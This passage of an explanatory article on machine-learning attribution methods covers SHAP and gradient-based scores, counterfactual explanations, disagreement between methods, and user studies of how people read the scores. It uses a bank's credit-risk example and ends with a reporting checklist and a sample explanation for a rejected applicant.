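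Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They raised and lowered single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether attribution scores could predict which direction gave the higher average output and which features changed the output most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that samples close to the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

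These tests measure the effects of small changes, while SHAP compares the input with cases from the whole dataset. The results are strong evidence against using SHAP scores as local advice, but not against the contrastive reading, on which a score of 3 in the table is correct as the amount by which the output is higher at 0 than at 2. Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" result showed only that an explanation must fit badly in some neighbourhood. The theorem goes further by showing that this can happen in the neighbourhood of the explained input itself.

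Several tasks escape the theorem. If the user knows that the model is linear, they can work out the slope from the score. For a small enough change, the gradient shows whether the output responds. For larger changes, the user can simply run the model on them. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect any effect of at least ε within a distance δ. If we try n random values in that range, our chance of noticing the effect is, in the worst case,

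1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

with no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the model give a 92% chance. The cost grows quickly when features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%.

Their theorem relies on models being flexible. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead proves an impossibility result using very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features rather than single ones.

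### Getting a different decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would lead to a different decision. Pawar and colleagues trace the standard method to Wachter and others (2017), who search for the closest input to the original that falls in another class. Attribution starts from a given alternative and divides the difference in output, whereas a counterfactual method searches for the alternative.

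The bank's applicant has a risk of 45 and needs to get it down to 20. The two versions of the bank's rule give them identical attributions but different counterfactual explanations:

| Bank's rule | Scores for income, missed payments and debt | Smallest change that leads to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Either fault adds 30 points | 10, 15, 15 | No missed payments, and debt of 50% or less |
| Only both faults together add 30 points | 10, 15, 15 | Either of these changes alone |

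Although income has a positive score, the applicant can keep their income of $35,000 in both cases. The attribution explains a 40-point gap between two people, but the applicant needs to close only 25 points of it. The counterfactual explanation is more useful than the attribution for someone who wants a different decision.

The change still has to be one the person can make. This applicant can't undo the missed payments and would have to wait until both were more than a year old. Kumar and colleagues cite Ustun and others (2019), who search only among features people can change, a problem known as actionable recourse. Usually several different changes would each lead to a different decision, so a method called DiCE returns a varied set of counterfactuals. Pawar and colleagues treat a feature that changes in most of them as more necessary to the original decision.

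Attribution scores are least reliable as advice for people close to the decision boundary, who could often get a different decision with the smallest change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and others that methods whose scores vary smoothly with the input can fail near the boundary, because the direction a person should move in can switch abruptly.

Counterfactual explanations have limits too. They describe what the current model would do with a different application, and the bank may have a new model by the time the applicant reapplies. They also do not divide a difference between two predictions among the features, so attribution is the better tool when an applicant wants to know why a neighbour's predicted risk is 30 points lower, or an auditor wants to know what separates two groups of applicants. If the applicant already has a change in mind, such as reducing their debt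 to 45%, the bank can run the model on that change without using any explanation method.

### When methods disagree

Many data scientists run several attribution methods on the same prediction and get conflicting results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. By disagreement they meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs. All but one accepted that attribution values were not comparable between methods.

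Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same superpixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

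Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for methods to find the true explanation, so each method ends up with a different false one. This assumes that there is a single true explanation. Their results on tabular data fit at least as well with the account that methods agree when they measure similar things. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Gradient × input also multiplies by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients by the feature's distance from a reference.

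Sarpong and Commey draw the general lesson that a disagreement is informative about the model only if both methods share a definition of missing features, a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the input. They recommend these checks before treating two methods as being in conflict:

1. Confirm that both explain the same output and use the same features, for example pixels in both cases.
2. Compare their references and how they replace missing features.
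3. Compare each result with a more precise run of the same method, to measure the approximation error.

If the first two checks turn up a difference, the methods measure different things, and the user has to decide which one they want. If only the third does, at least one result is too noisy and needs more samples. If all the checks pass and the scores still differ, the methods may divide credit by different rules, as the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients do for x₁x₂², in which case neither is wrong. But if two programs are meant to compute the same quantity with the same settings and give different answers after long runs, one of them contains an error.

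Few people in Krishna and colleagues' study worked this way. In an online survey, 25 researchers and practitioners chose which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, over several pairs. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7.0%. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). The paper reports that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by personal rules of thumb or do not know how to resolve them, but this figure comes from only the 14 participants who said they had met the problem at work.

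*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much they agree. This might make a model easier to work with, but it changes the model so that different questions have similar answers, and users would still need to know which question they were asking.

### What people do with the scores

Early evidence suggested that even specialists misread attributions. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Kaur and others observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many participants misunderstood what SHAP's output represented, yet relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. In Passi and Jackson's earlier study of a corporate data science team, managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions,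 a way of using scores that can only confirm what people already believe.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could apply what they had learned from explanations to new cases. The study gave LIME explanations to 24 people with technical backgrounds and SHAP explanations to another 22, all for a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. In a trial run, participants had relied on what they already knew about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanations, so the main study labelled the features F1 to F5.

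In one study, people understood SHAP's explanations significantly less well for homes near the model's decision boundary. Adding explanations of counterfactual examples and of the model's mistakes helped both groups predict what the model would do. This supports giving people explicit alternatives to compare, although the study added both kinds of example together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

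The largest of these studies is Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' audit from April 2026, whose results for marginal and conditional scores appeared earlier. The participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts, decided whether cases were risky, both with and without explanations. They saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The layout never changed, and participants did not know which kind of Shapley score they were seeing. The table gives the results for the other six kinds. The odds for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation:

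| What replaces missing features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values spread evenly over each feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values drawn from the data, one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Counterfactual versions of the case | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

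No kind of score reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its help justifies. The increases in confidence are better established than the accuracy results, which are imprecise. For the highest accuracy figure, 1.19, the standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.7, which is consistent with either a moderate benefit or a small harm.

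The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the contrastive view. Restricting the references to cases with a particular output is close to what Merrick and Taly recommend, and it produced the scores that differed most between cases on either side of the decision boundary. Yet participants found these explanations less clear than average, possibly because every kind of score was displayed the same way and people had to interpret the bars without knowing what the comparison was. The audit shows that changing the references behind an unlabelled chart does not help people decide better, but it did not test explanations that state the foil.

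None of the standard automated measures of explanation quality predicted higher clarity or confidence, so they were no substitute for asking people. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist from July 2026 has ten items for any study that uses attribution scores. This is how the bank could fill it in for its applicant:

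| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The risk model; predicted risk in percentage points |
| Features and display | Income, missed payments and debt; scores shown with their signs |
| References | One applicant with an income of $55,000, no missed payments and debt of 20% |
| Replacement for missing features | The reference applicant's values |
| Path or order of changes | All six orders of the three features |
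| Guaranteed properties | Scores add up to the 40-point difference; ignored features score zero |
| Approximation and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity checks | Scores change when the bank scrambles the model's rules |
| Faithfulness and stability | Replacing missed payments and debt lowers the risk to 15; scores stay the same at an income of $36,000 |
| Known failure modes | Scores do not show whether one fault is enough or both are needed |

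The sanity checks come from earlier work by Adebayo and others. One replaces a model's learned weights with random ones, and another retrains the model on shuffled labels. If the attributions barely change, they cannot depend much on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey treat these checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

The first four items matter most for interpreting a score, because they supply the missing parts of the sentence at the start of this section. The next five help other researchers reproduce the calculation and judge its quality. The last item is most likely to prevent a false inference, if its warnings are specific. For example, the bank's warning that paying down debt may not be enough is useful to the applicant, but "Attributions may be misleading" would not help anyone.

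The checklist is for people who publish or audit attributions, and a rejected applicant needs something shorter. The bank could write: "We estimated your risk at 45 points, and our limit is 20. An applicant we approved, who earns $55,000, has no missed payments and has debt of 20%, had a risk of 5. Your lower income accounts for 10 points of the difference, and your missed payments and debt together account for the other 30. We would approve you at your present income if you had no missed payments in the past year and your debt were 50% or less." Giving a single figure for missed payments and debt avoids suggesting that each adds 15 points on its own, and the last sentence tells the applicant what would change the decision.
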